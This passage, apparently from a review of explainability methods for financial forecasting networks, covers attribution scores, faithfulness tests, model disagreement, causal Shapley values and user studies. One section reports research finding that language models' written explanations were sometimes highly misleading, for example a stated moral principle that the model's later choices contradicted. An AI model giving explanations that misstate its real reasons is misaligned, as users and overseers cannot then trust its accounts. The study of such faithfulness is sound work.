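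The lab also takes thinner lines to mean that a unit contributes less to the next output, but the contribution depends on both the weight and the value it multiplies, as with attention weights. Even with this corrected, a trader would gain little from the display, because a hidden unit has no financial meaning. DeepVix is a clear exception to Arsenault and colleagues' claim that visual explanations are generally easy to understand because they are visual.

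*Artificial Intelligence Approaches Applied To The Financial Forecasting Domain* (Corriga, 2022) presents Hawkeye as a way to interpret trained networks, but the tool concentrates on their results. Its main screen has a summary box and a plot area, where the user can view all the training passes, a range of them or one. A filter selects part of the test period, and the measures include financial ones. A developer could use such a display to find that a network made all its profit in one year. That would be a good reason to distrust the network, but it would not show which inputs led to the profitable forecasts.

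### Uncertainty on the screen

DeepClue shades an area around its forecast to show "risk", which it calculates differently from a usual uncertainty band. Part of every forecast comes from constants in the network's last layers instead of from words. Shi and colleagues treat this part as the effect of information outside the news, and use its size as the risk of forecasting from text. However, the constants are the same every day, so they cannot contain information about any particular day's market.

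A forecast can also be unreliable even when it comes almost entirely from words. On 20 April, one group of keywords contributed $13.64 of the $15.39 forecast for Google, and some of the words that contributed most came from advertisements. The shaded area was still useful for a rough comparison of the two networks, since over the whole month it was larger for the Twitter network than for the news network.

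A band based on past errors is more useful because it shows how far the outcome is likely to be from the forecast. Its width depends on which past days are used. Suppose nine in ten of the example forecaster's errors are within 3 points over a whole year, but within 7 points on turbulent days. If the forecast for tomorrow's volatility is 30, the whole-year band runs from 27 to 33 and the turbulent-day band from 23 to 37. A risk manager who must act if volatility is 25 or more would see only from the second band that it could easily turn out lower.

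A dashboard can show confidence as a single number instead. Arsenault and colleagues suggest this would help a portfolio manager decide whether to trust a model. They describe a 2023 method by Çelik and colleagues that uses LIME to attach a probability to each forecast from a random forest, so that users can ignore forecasts below a chosen probability. The probability comes from LIME's approximation of the forest, so it is useful only if forecasts given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

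### Summaries of computed scores

Software companies now offer language models that create charts and answer questions about them, and some argue that these models will replace dashboards. Dhanoa and colleagues interviewed 16 dashboard experts in 14 countries about this prediction between November 2025 and August 2026. Almost all expected dashboards to survive for monitoring, reporting and recurring questions. They worried that generated content would take effort to check and that personalised displays would weaken people's shared understanding of the data. The experts came from many fields and half were academics, so their views are informed expectations about dashboards in general, not findings about finance.

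The worry about personalised displays applies to forecasts. Suppose one risk manager gets a summary based on Shapley values, which attributes 3 points of today's forecast to volume, and another gets one based on removal, which attributes 6. If neither manager is told which method was used, they may argue about a difference that comes from the methods rather than the market.

When a language model summarises scores that another method has computed, a reader can check the text against the numbers. "Yesterday's turbulence added 9 points, heavy trading 3 and the previous month 2" is a correct summary of today's Shapley values. "With normal trading, the forecast would have been 27" is wrong, although it seems to restate those values, because the forecast would have been 24. "Heavy trading will make the market more volatile" is a different mistake, because it presents a fact about the model as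 a claim about the market. A safer system would insert the computed numbers into fixed sentences and rerun the forecaster before stating what would have happened.

### Reasons from the forecaster itself

A language model can also make the forecast and write the reasons for it, in which case the text may not be based on any computed scores. For example, the model might forecast volatility of 30 for tomorrow and write that trading was unusually heavy. Heavy trading could be the real reason for the forecast, or the model could be repeating what people usually write about high forecasts. If the model writes its reasons first, they can influence the forecast, because each new word depends on the text so far. Reasons written after the forecast cannot have influenced it, though they may still correctly describe how the model reached it.

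One way to test such an account is to change the input it mentions. If the model still forecasts 30 when trading is normal, heavy trading was not a necessary reason. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a general test. A language model answers a question and explains its answer. Five other models then predict how it will answer a similar question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

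$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

*A* is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raise it from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions described a person and asked for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether they had heart disease or earned more than $50,000 a year. The two questions in a pair differed in at most two details. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

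But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors were wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and wrote that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men, although anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight.

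In the income questions, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading when the two people differed in education, and 1.25 times as likely when they differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race or age did not raise the rate. Mayne and colleagues think the explanations were misleading mainly because the models had trouble describing how they used the details most relevant to the task, not because they were hiding social bias.

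None of the tasks involved a financial time series, so the percentages may not carry over to forecasts of prices or inflation. A bank could run the same test on its own forecaster by showing staff one day's inputs, forecast and written reasons, then asking them what the model would forecast on a similar day. If the reasons did not improve their answers, the bank should not present those reasons as an explanation.

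### Shapley values for a language model's inflation views

Researchers can also explain a language model's answer without asking it for reasons. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 answer a Bank of England inflation survey as if it were various members of the British public. In each prompt, they described a person and gave recent price rises for food, restaurants, energy and everything else. They then asked how much prices had risen over the past year and told the model to choose an option without explaining its choice.

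To calculate Shapley values, Anesti and colleagues switched the price information between its level in early 2023 and its long-run average. They treated food and restaurants as one group, so each person needed only eight prompts. They set the model to pick its most likely answer every time so that random variation wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the prompt.

| | Long-run average | Early 2023 | Share of spending |
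|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 2.4% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Restaurants and cafes | 3.8% | 9.8% | 7.4% |
| Energy | 4.2% | 88% | 4.1% |
| Everything else | 1.7% | 5% | 78.9% |

These figures provide a benchmark. For someone who weighted each price rise by its share of spending, the Shapley value of a group would be its share times the change in its inflation rate, or about 1.8 points for food and restaurants together, 3.4 for energy and 2.6 for everything else. Anesti and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was especially sensitive to food prices, as people are, and that it lacked a consistent model of consumer price inflation.

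Adding the price information to the prompts raised the model's average answer from 3.2% to 10.8%, compared with 8.6% for real respondents and official inflation of 9.2%. For inflation five years ahead, the model averaged 5.4% and real respondents 3.9%. The model's individual answers hardly matched those of the people it was imitating, with a correlation of only 0.03 for current inflation. The Shapley values therefore explain GPT-3.5's answers but are weak evidence about why any particular person gave theirs.

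They also explain only the effect of information in the prompt. Anesti and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because its training data ended in September 2021, before the inflation surge. When they gave later models no price information, the average answer was about 3 percentage points higher for each later year of release, even among some models with the same stated training cutoff. They suspect that later fine-tuning had introduced knowledge of the surge. That knowledge would raise the answer before any price information was added, so none of the increase would be attributed to the prompt.

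### Features inside a language model

Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can look for influences that appear in neither the prompt nor the written reasons. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite those numbers as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Some of these features respond mainly to one recognisable subject. If a feature for the 2022 energy crisis were active while a model answered a question that did not mention energy, the model might be using information it learned in training. A researcher could switch the feature off and ask again. A lower answer would show that the feature had affected the forecast.

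Feature names need as much care as component names. People choose them by looking at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, so a feature named "inflation" might respond to any large percentage. Testing it on texts that contain large percentages unrelated to prices would reveal the mistake.

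## Whether an explanation is true of the model and of the market

Even if a model forecasts well, a high score for one of its inputs does not show that the input drives prices or inflation. The score can misdescribe the model, equally accurate models can work differently, and an input can predict an outcome without causing it. Studies of financial forecasters often treat an explanation as a discovery about the market, but each step of that inference needs its own evidence.

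### Removing the highest-ranked inputs

If an explanation correctly identifies the inputs that matter, replacing those inputs should change the forecast more than replacing inputs at random. Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, based two measures of faithfulness on this idea. The area over the perturbation curve for regression (AOPCR) replaces the highest-ranked input, then the top two, and so on up to the top *K*, and averages the falls in the forecast:

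$$AOPCR = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus 1:k})\bigr]$$

Here $x_{\setminus 1:k}$ is the input with its *k* highest-ranked values replaced. Ozyegen and colleagues set *K* to 10, drew the replacements at random from the same variable's other values, and averaged over many draws. A larger fall means a better ranking. Their other measure, the ablation percentage threshold (APT), is the share of inputs they had to replace before the forecast changed by 10%, so lower is better.

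In the example forecaster, we can use the baseline values as replacements and set *K* to 2:

| Ranking | Forecast without the top input | Forecast without the top two | AOPCR | APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d*, *v*, *m* (Shapley values) | 18 | 18 | 12 | 33% |
| *d*, *m*, *v* (integrated gradients) | 18 | 16 | 13 | 33% |
| *m*, *v*, *d* (a poor ranking) | 28 | 22 | 5 | 67% |

Both measures detect the poor ranking. But integrated gradients gets a better AOPCR than Shapley values, even though it gives volume a score of zero when returning volume alone to normal would lower today's forecast by 6 points. Once *d* is back at its baseline, volume has no effect, so a ranking that puts *v* second gets no further change in the forecast from removing it. AOPCR also depends only on the order of the inputs, so it cannot show whether the scores are the right size.

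Ozyegen and colleagues forecast household electricity use and the daily sales of a drugstore chain. They compared SHAP with two forms of removal, one that replaces a value with its average over the whole series and one that uses its average over the input window. The table shows the results for their LSTM, averaged over tests on the inputs that raised the forecast and those that lowered it:

| | Electricity, AOPCR | Electricity, APT | Sales, AOPCR | Sales, APT |
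|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.128 | 14% | 0.097 | 18% |
| Removal, series average | 0.112 | 12% | 0.091 | 15% |
| Removal, window average | 0.074 | 15% | 0.075 | 22% |
| Random ranking | 0.000 | 52% | 0.000 | 41% |

All three methods clearly beat a random ranking, but SHAP did best on AOPCR and removal with the series average did best on APT. For boosted trees, SHAP was best on both measures. For a feed-forward network on the sales data, removal had an APT of about 85%, barely better than the 88% for a random ranking, while SHAP's was 68%. A method that works for one network may therefore fail on another. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, also note that different methods give different results on the same task.

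These tests share a weakness with the methods they assess. Replacing a value at random can put a spike into a smooth series, and the forecast may change because of the spike rather than the lost information. Explanation methods that work by removing inputs also have an advantage, because the tests remove inputs too.

### Adding an input with a known effect

Another way to test an explanation is to add an input whose effect is known in advance. Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, applied this test to forecasts of daily sales in 70 Walmart store departments. Their forecaster combined many models, so they trained boosted trees to imitate it and explained the trees. They then added an artificial price variable with a chosen effect on sales, retrained the trees and computed SHAP values, which had a correlation of 0.961 with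 the true effect.

A correlation does not check the size of the scores, which could all be half as large as they should be and still correlate perfectly. The test also covered only one input acting alone, so it would not show whether SHAP handles a joint effect such as the example's jump. Because the test used the imitation, its result applies to the original forecaster only if fidelity is high. Zhao and Ma found that fidelity was higher for series with more regular patterns. Daily stock returns have very little pattern, so the approach might work less well for them.

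### Whether the scores add up

If Shapley values or integrated gradients do not add up to the difference between the forecast and the baseline forecast, the calculation has gone wrong. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) found that the scores from DeepSHAP (the method behind DeepExplainer) did not add up to their transformers' volatility forecasts. The software also displayed a warning that it did not support one of the layers.

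Cortesi and colleagues switched to KernelSHAP for the transformers. Its scores did add up, but they point out that this is weak evidence because the method partly forces the scores to do so. They therefore repeated the calculation with a different random sample of input subsets, and again with twice as many subsets. The ten most important lags stayed the same each time, and the scores hardly changed.

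Scores can also add up correctly and still be wrong. In the example, giving all 14 points to the monthly average would pass the check. A user should reject scores that fail the check but needs other evidence before accepting scores that pass.

### What attribution methods cannot guarantee

Even correctly calculated scores may not answer the user's question, such as how the output responds when an input moves a little from its present value. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without further assumptions about the model, scores with two properties cannot guarantee better than random guessing on that question. The first property is that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. The second is that, if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each score depends only on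 that input's function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

Two forecasters can give an input the same importance score but respond differently when that input changes. Suppose both use only yesterday's volatility, *d*, and both forecast 16 when *d* is 15 and 30 when *d* is 30. The first forecast rises steadily between these points. The second climbs to 32 when *d* reaches 25, then falls by 0.4 for each further point. When *d* is 30 and the baseline is 15, *d* scores 14 in both, the difference between the two forecasts. But if *d* were slightly above 30, the first forecast would be higher and the second lower, so the score is not enough to predict the direction of the change.

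The theorem puts a limit on any rule that uses the scores to choose between two such behaviours:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Suppose the rule decides whether a rise in *d* would lower the forecast. Sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of being right among models where the rise would lower the forecast, and specificity is its lowest chance of being right among models where the rise would not. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the scores can bring their sum above 1. The proof assumes a class of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near today's input with any behaviour further away. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not.

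The theorem covers every possible network, but training produces only some of them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used explanation methods to predict whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but failed in many other cases. None of the tasks was a financial forecast.

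A better reply is that Shapley values are not meant to predict the effect of a small change. They divide the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline among the inputs, and that baseline may be far from the case being explained. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. They give a formula for the number of runs needed when there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. In one example, detecting whether a 5% change in an input can move the output by 1% takes five runs for over 90% sensitivity, or about 20,000 if ten inputs can all change together.

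Correlated inputs can make separate scores for each input fail, even in very simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one group of correlated inputs is enough to cause this, and it recommends scoring groups instead, as in the earlier split of the example forecast between yesterday and the month before.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit. When inputs are strongly correlated, a ranking cannot simultaneously match the model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of inputs in order. Suppose two equally good networks rely on a pair of correlated inputs in opposite orders. The ranking must either change between the networks or be wrong about at least one of them, unless it leaves the two inputs tied.

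If two inputs are interchangeable, retraining the model can randomly change which one ranks as more important. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Financial forecasters may well have the same problem, because neighbouring lags of volatility are highly correlated.

### Twelve kinds of volatility network

Cortesi and colleagues tested how much equally accurate forecasters can differ. They used daily data from 2000 to 2024 on the companies in the S&P 500, including companies that later left the index. They estimated each stock's daily volatility from its opening, high, low and closing prices. Each network used a stock's volatility on the last 100 days to forecast the next day's.

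Cortesi and colleagues combined four network types with three optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all weights, Adam adapts the step size for each weight, and Muon adjusts whole matrices of weights together. The researchers tuned each of the 12 combinations separately and trained it 13 times from different random seeds. They tested the networks on 564,795 observations from May 2020 to December 2024.

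The table gives the average squared error as a share of the variance of the outcomes. Zero would be a perfect forecast, and 1 would be no better than always forecasting the average:

| | Adam | Muon | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.5752 | 0.5770 | 0.5781 |
| Convolutional | 0.5747 | 0.5758 | 0.5905 |
| LSTM | 0.5769 | 0.5783 | 0.5899 |
| Transformer | 0.5751 | 0.5764 | 0.5761 |

A HAR formula with average volatility over the last 5, 22 and 66 days had an error of 0.5671, lower than any of the networks. The best network matched an ordinary linear regression on the 100 lags, at 0.5751. After correcting for the number of tests, Cortesi and colleagues found a significant difference in only 7 of the 66 possible pairs of combinations. The other pairs could still differ, because some combinations varied a lot between seeds, but a stricter test showed that 45 pairs were equal to within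 0.01.

The forecasts differed more than the errors. In a further experiment, Cortesi and colleagues trained networks of the same type with different optimisers, keeping the starting weights, the training data and its order the same. Two networks' forecasts typically differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while their typical errors differed by less than 0.7%. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimiser moved the forecasts at least 1.3 times as far as changing the starting weights did, and in one case 7.8 times as far.

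These gaps are real but modest. Any two networks made mostly the same errors, with a correlation of at least 0.986. The experiment used only three sets of starting weights. In the main runs, which used 13 seeds and did not match the starting weights, the optimiser had a clearly larger effect than the seed in only 4 of the 12 comparisons. Each optimiser also had its own tuned settings, so the comparison is between whole training recipes.

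The networks also responded differently to the same shock. Cortesi and colleagues set all 100 lags to their averages and then varied one. Convolutional networks trained with different optimisers differed in how strongly the forecast responded to yesterday's volatility and in how much the response levelled off for large shocks.

SHAP scores for the lags differed too. LSTMs trained with Adam relied mainly on recent days, while those trained with Muon also gave considerable weight to a band of earlier days. Someone who took the scores as facts about the market would conclude from the Adam LSTM that volatility has a short memory and from the Muon LSTM that it has a long one. Their errors, 0.5769 and 0.5783, are too close to favor either. The profiles are estimates based on 150 forecasts for each LSTM, and Cortesi and colleagues warn that correlated lags may not have a unique explanation.

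Part of the explanation may come from a training setting. When Cortesi and colleagues continued training a feed-forward network with a step size ten times smaller, it fitted the training data more closely than a network that kept the old step size. So the step size helped determine which function the network learned.

### Different trades from equally accurate forecasts

To see whether the differences matter in practice, Cortesi and colleagues invested equally each day in the fifth of stocks with the highest forecast volatility. From 2000 to 2024, the networks' portfolios had similar Sharpe ratios (average return divided by its volatility), from 0.411 to 0.429. But average daily turnover, the share of the portfolio replaced each day, ranged from 10.5% to 16.6%.

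Most of that period was training data, so the test period is better evidence. The gap there was almost the same, with turnover between 10.7% and 16.8% a day. If replacing holdings costs 0.1% of their value, the extra trading would cost about 1.5% of the portfolio each year. A firm choosing between these networks by forecast error would not see this cost. But the portfolios used only one trained network for each combination, so some of the gap may come from the random seed rather than the optimiser.

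### Two models for the same forecast

The situation in which many different models fit and predict the data about equally well is called underspecification, a term that D'Amour and colleagues introduced in 2020. The statistician Leo Breiman had described it in 2001 as the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For a chosen tolerance ε, the Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as good as the best:

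$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{\,f : \text{error}(f) \le \text{lowest error} + \varepsilon\,\}$$

A second version of the example forecaster shows how two models in this set can disagree. It has the same formula, except that the jump needs the monthly average *m* to be above 18 instead of *d* to be above 25:

$$\text{forecast} = 4 + 0.4d + 0.4m + \begin{cases} 6 & \text{if } m > 18 \text{ and } v > 1.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

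Both versions forecast 16 on the calm baseline day and 30 today, but for different reasons:

| | Jump needs *d* above 25 | Jump needs *m* above 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of *d* | 9 | 6 |
| Shapley value of *m* | 2 | 5 |
| Shapley value of *v* | 3 | 3 |
| Forecast if *d* had been 15 | 18 | 24 |
| Forecast if *m* had been 15 | 28 | 22 |

Both sets of Shapley values are exact, and each is true of its own model. But a risk manager who wants to know whether one calm day would bring the forecast below 20 gets opposite answers from the two models.

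Past data may not settle which model is better. The forecasts differ only on heavy-trading days when either *d* is above 25 or *m* is above 18, but not both. These days are rare because turbulent days tend to follow turbulent months. If there were four in a year of 250 trading days, and each model was closer on two of them, the models could have the same error. The most useful test would be to find more of these days, such as a sudden shock with heavy trading after a calm month, and check which forecast was closer.

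Real forecasters leave much more room for disagreement, because they have more inputs and the outcomes they predict are noisy. For example, the two designs of Deep-$\pi^*$ produced different explanations for the same rise in trend inflation. A similar ambiguity arises within a single network when different attention weights produce the same output.

### Prediction and causation

Even if only one model fitted the data, its explanation would not show what causes market movements. Suppose news makes people trade heavily today and makes prices volatile tomorrow. Trading volume would then help forecast volatility, and a faithful explanation would give volume a high score. But if an exchange limited trading today, prices would still be volatile tomorrow because of the news.

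*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a version of the Shapley value that takes account of how the inputs affect one another. The calculation needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For each set of inputs *S*, it uses the average forecast that would result if someone set those inputs to today's values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

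The term *do* means that the inputs in *S* are changed from outside, which changes their effects according to the graph but not their causes. Ordinary Shapley values instead leave every input not in *S* at its baseline.

In the original example forecaster, suppose turbulence makes people trade more, so that raising *d* to 30 also raises *v* to 2. Setting *d* alone then raises the forecast from 16 to 28, while setting *v* alone does nothing. If *d* is set first, it adds 12 points and *v* adds nothing. If *v* is set first, it adds nothing and *d* still adds 12. The causal Shapley values are therefore 12 for *d* and 0 for *v*. Other graphs give other answers for the same forecaster:

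| Assumed causal graph | *d* | *v* | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulence causes heavy trading | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Heavy trading causes turbulence | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| News causes both | 9 | 3 | 2 |

If *d* and *v* always rise together, the data look the same in all three cases, so the user has to choose the graph using other knowledge. For instance, a technical interruption to trading could show whether less trading makes the market calmer. Instead of drawing every arrow, the user can sort the inputs into groups in causal order and say whether the inputs within each group affect one another or share a hidden cause.

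Conditional Shapley values depend only on correlations, so they give *d* and *v* 6 points each under all three graphs. Asymmetric Shapley values count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If heavy trading causes turbulence, they give all 12 points to *v*, whereas causal Shapley values give 3 to *d* because a turbulent day would raise the forecast even with normal trading.

Some researchers argue that explaining a model does not require a causal graph of the world. A user can enter any trading volume into the forecaster without changing the other inputs, so ordinary Shapley values already describe what causes the model's output. This is right for questions about the software, but causal Shapley values are useful for asking how the forecast would respond to a real event that changes several inputs.

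Neither version shows what causes the outcome. Causal Shapley values describe how inputs affect the forecast, but a forecaster can rely on an input that has no effect on the market. In the news example, volume gets 3 points even though changing it would not affect tomorrow's volatility. To show that an input drives the market, we need evidence of how the market responds when that input changes for an unrelated reason.

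### Explaining many models at once

One response to underspecification is to explain many models instead of one. Volume contributes 3 points in both example models, but *d* contributes between 6 and 9 and *m* between 2 and 5. Reporting these ranges would show a user which scores depend on the choice of model.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models, which reduces the rate at which rankings reverse to below 1%. Inputs that are interchangeable then come out as ties. They also give a formula for the number of models needed to separate two inputs:

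$$M_{\min} = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here Δ is the average difference between the two inputs' scores, and σ is how much that difference varies between models. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough, but if Δ is a tenth of σ, it takes 271.

An average of several models' Shapley values does not explain any one model's forecast. For the two example models, the averages are 7.5 for *d*, 3.5 for *m* and 3 for *v*, which is wrong for both. But if a firm also averages the models' forecasts, these values correctly explain the average forecast, because its Shapley values are the averages of the models' Shapley values. The explanation would then change less when the firm retrains the models.

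A useful set of models should vary the network type, the optimiser and the period of training data, because changing only the random seed would not have revealed the disagreement between Deep-$\pi^*$'s two designs. Even complete agreement among the models would not establish a cause, since every model in the news example could rely on volume.

### Detecting a change in the market

Explanations might also help detect when the market changes, but if the forecaster stays the same, its scores change only when its inputs do. In the example, volume can score zero for months and then 3 on a turbulent day, even though its relationship to volatility has not changed. A monitoring system that treated the change in score as a new relationship would raise a false alarm.

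If the firm retrains the forecaster every month, a change in the scores could reflect a new relationship or just a different random seed. Training several networks each month would help the firm tell which. Suppose the average score for interest rates rises from 2 to 4 between January and June. If scores within each month range over 3 points, the rise may be due to chance. If they stay within 0.2 points, the new data have probably changed what the networks learn. But a few unusual months can cause such a change without a lasting new relationship, especially when inputs are correlated, so the firm still needs to check whether the old forecaster has become less accurate.

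### Explanations as debugging aids

A more modest use of explanations is to find faults. A portfolio manager or developer can use importance scores this way without believing that the scores reveal what drives the market. When an analyst found that the word "chat" was raising a forecast of Google's share price, reading the tweets was enough to show that something was wrong.

Using an explanation to find faults in a model still requires the explanation to be faithful to that model. In tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing on some tasks, including finding out whether a network responds to a particular input. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster ignores an input. A developer who suspects that spam affects a forecast can check by adding some to the input and running the forecaster again.

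## Which explanations help which users

An explanation can accurately reflect how a model makes its forecasts and still not help the person who reads it. The direct test of whether it helps is to give people forecasts with and without the explanation and compare their decisions.

### Trading decisions by beginners

Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues ran such a test with 184 people who had little or no experience of trading stocks, reported in *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (2023). Each person made four decisions, two about buying a stock and two about selling one. The screen showed a price chart, five indicators and a forecast of whether the price would rise over the next week, with a confidence percentage. The forecasts came from random forests, not neural networks. Participants earned £5, plus £0.50 for each correct decision.

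Everyone saw four versions of the screen, one per decision: one with no explanation, one listing the three most similar past cases, one colouring the inputs by SHAP score, and one giving an IF-THEN rule. Forecast confidence was either low (12% to 55%) or high (75% to 90%). The forests were right about 71% of the time on test data, but Cau and colleagues chose the cases so that half the forecasts were wrong at each confidence level.

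The table covers the 734 decisions that remained after attention checks. Cau and colleagues report some of the percentages directly, and the rest follow from their regression coefficients.

| Confidence | Explanation | Followed the forecast when it was right | Followed the forecast when it was wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 46% | 37% | 52.4% |
| Low | Similar past cases | 46% | 48% | about 49% |
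| Low | Feature scores | 33% | 52% | about 40% |
| Low | Rule | 39% | 55% | about 41% |
| High | None | 39% | 63% | about 38% |
| High | Similar past cases | 39% | 53% | 43.0% |
| High | Feature scores | 46% | 41% | 52.5% |
| High | Rule | 55% | 54% | 50.5% |

People did best with feature scores or a rule when the model's confidence was high, and with no explanation when it was low. Cau and colleagues therefore recommend using the model's confidence to decide whether to show an explanation.

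The evidence for this advice is weaker than it looks. No type of explanation helped overall. Averaged over the two confidence levels, people were right about 45% or 46% of the time in all four conditions, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The apparent benefit at high confidence also depends on an odd result in the comparison group, which followed 63% of the wrong forecasts but only 39% of the right ones. Each of those two percentages comes from about 46 decisions, so part of the pattern may be chance.

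Cau and colleagues also conclude that feature scores and rules encourage appropriate trust, meaning that people accept good advice and reject bad advice. But people who saw a rule with a confident forecast followed 55% of the right forecasts and 54% of the wrong ones, so the rule did not help them tell the two apart. Feature scores did slightly better, at 46% and 41%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

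The low-confidence results suggest caution with feature scores, which were associated with more use of wrong forecasts and less use of right ones. The overall fall in correct decisions narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). Participants also ranked the explanation below the charts and the forecast as a decision aid, so an explanation may influence even people who consider it less helpful.

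The experiment's design allows only limited conclusions about real use, because forecasts marked 75% to 90% confident were right only half the time, so people gained nothing by trusting the confidence figure. If the forecasts had been right 71% of the time, and people had responded to them as they did to the confident forecasts with rules, they would have been right about 52% of the time, compared with 71% if they had followed every forecast.

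Similar past cases did no better than the other explanations for beginners, but that is weak evidence of how economists would use historical precedents. For each case, the beginners saw a date, the price, the indicator values and the model's forecast, whereas an economist who sees "1979" already knows what happened that year.

### Recognising how a forecaster behaves

In *INSIGHTS*, Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can learn a model's general behaviour from a few well-chosen forecasts. Their method, also called INSIGHTS, scores each stretch of a series for features that matter to the user, such as a steep trend or a sudden change. It then picks high-scoring stretches that differ from those it has already chosen. It lines up stretches in time before comparing them, so the same jump one day later does not count as a new kind of behaviour.

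The study recruited 103 people, mainly by advertising to science and engineering students. They saw six forecasts of Microsoft, Amazon or General Electric share prices. INSIGHTS selected the forecasts for 49 people, and an older method called ProtoDash selected them for the other 54. The forecasting model simply repeated the previous price and added random noise. In each of four questions, participants then had to identify which of three forecasts came from that model.

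The INSIGHTS group chose correctly 77% of the time and the ProtoDash group 68%, compared with 33% for guessing. The difference between the groups may be due to chance (p = 0.08). The INSIGHTS group also rated its examples as a more complete explanation and found the task less demanding. Both groups saw examples, so the study does not show how much examples help.

Recognising what a model is doing would help users judge stock forecasters. A model that repeats the latest price can look very accurate on a price chart, but someone who recognises this behaviour will know that it gives no reason to trade. Eini Porat and colleagues measured whether people recognised a model's behaviour, but did not measure trading decisions. They also interviewed three intensive-care doctors about example-based summaries of a heart-rate model. The doctors found the examples a good introduction to the model but wanted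 importance scores or similar details for individual predictions, so the two kinds of explanation may work best together.

### What finance professionals ask for

Neither experiment tested finance professionals, and DeepClue's trials with traders were informal. The dissertation *The relevance of explainable artificial intelligence* describes a long study of people using explanations inside a European financial institution, but they were monitoring transactions for money laundering.

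For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025. The interviewees treated accuracy and regulatory compliance as minimum requirements that a clear explanation could not replace. Cost and speed then limited what was practical. Ease of understanding influenced whether people trusted and used a system, and whether they could defend its results.

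Interviews like these show what professionals value, but not whether an explanation improves their decisions. The combinations below are therefore judgements based on what each method measures and what each user has to do. They draw partly on *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), a report by the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts. The report discusses six groups: developers, portfolio managers, risk teams, internal auditors, regulators and retail customers.

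### Developers

A developer deciding whether to change, retrain or release a forecaster can best start with the forecasts that went badly wrong. Shapley values for the error show which inputs made those forecasts worse, and a varied set of examples can show whether the failures have something in common. The developer can then alter the suspected input and rerun the model, or retrain without that input and compare the errors on new data.

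The likely misuse of importance scores is to delete every input with a low score. A useful input can score low because the network happened to rely on a close substitute, so the developer should retrain the network several times before deleting any inputs.

A developer can also misuse explanations when choosing between equally accurate networks. If a developer trains 20 of them and releases the one whose ranking of inputs looks most sensible, that ranking reflects the developer's beliefs as well as the data. It would be circular to cite it as evidence for those beliefs.

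### Portfolio managers

A portfolio manager decides how much to buy, sell or hold, so an explanation that shows how the position would change is more useful than one expressed in volatility points.

A manager who aims to keep a fund's volatility at 15% can divide 15 by the forecast volatility of stocks, invest that share of the fund in stocks and keep the rest in cash. The example forecast of 30 means holding 50% in stocks. With normal trading volume, the forecast would have been 24 and the share 62.5%. In a $100 million fund, the high volume figure reduces the stock holding by $12.5 million, which makes it worth checking whether the figure is an error or has a harmless cause.

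Subtracting volume's Shapley value of 3 from the forecast would give 27 and a share of 55.6%, so the manager would think less than half as much money depended on volume. The explanation that suits this decision combines a counterfactual in terms of the position, a few feature scores to show which inputs to check, and an error band based on similar days. A full list of lag scores would only slow the decision down.

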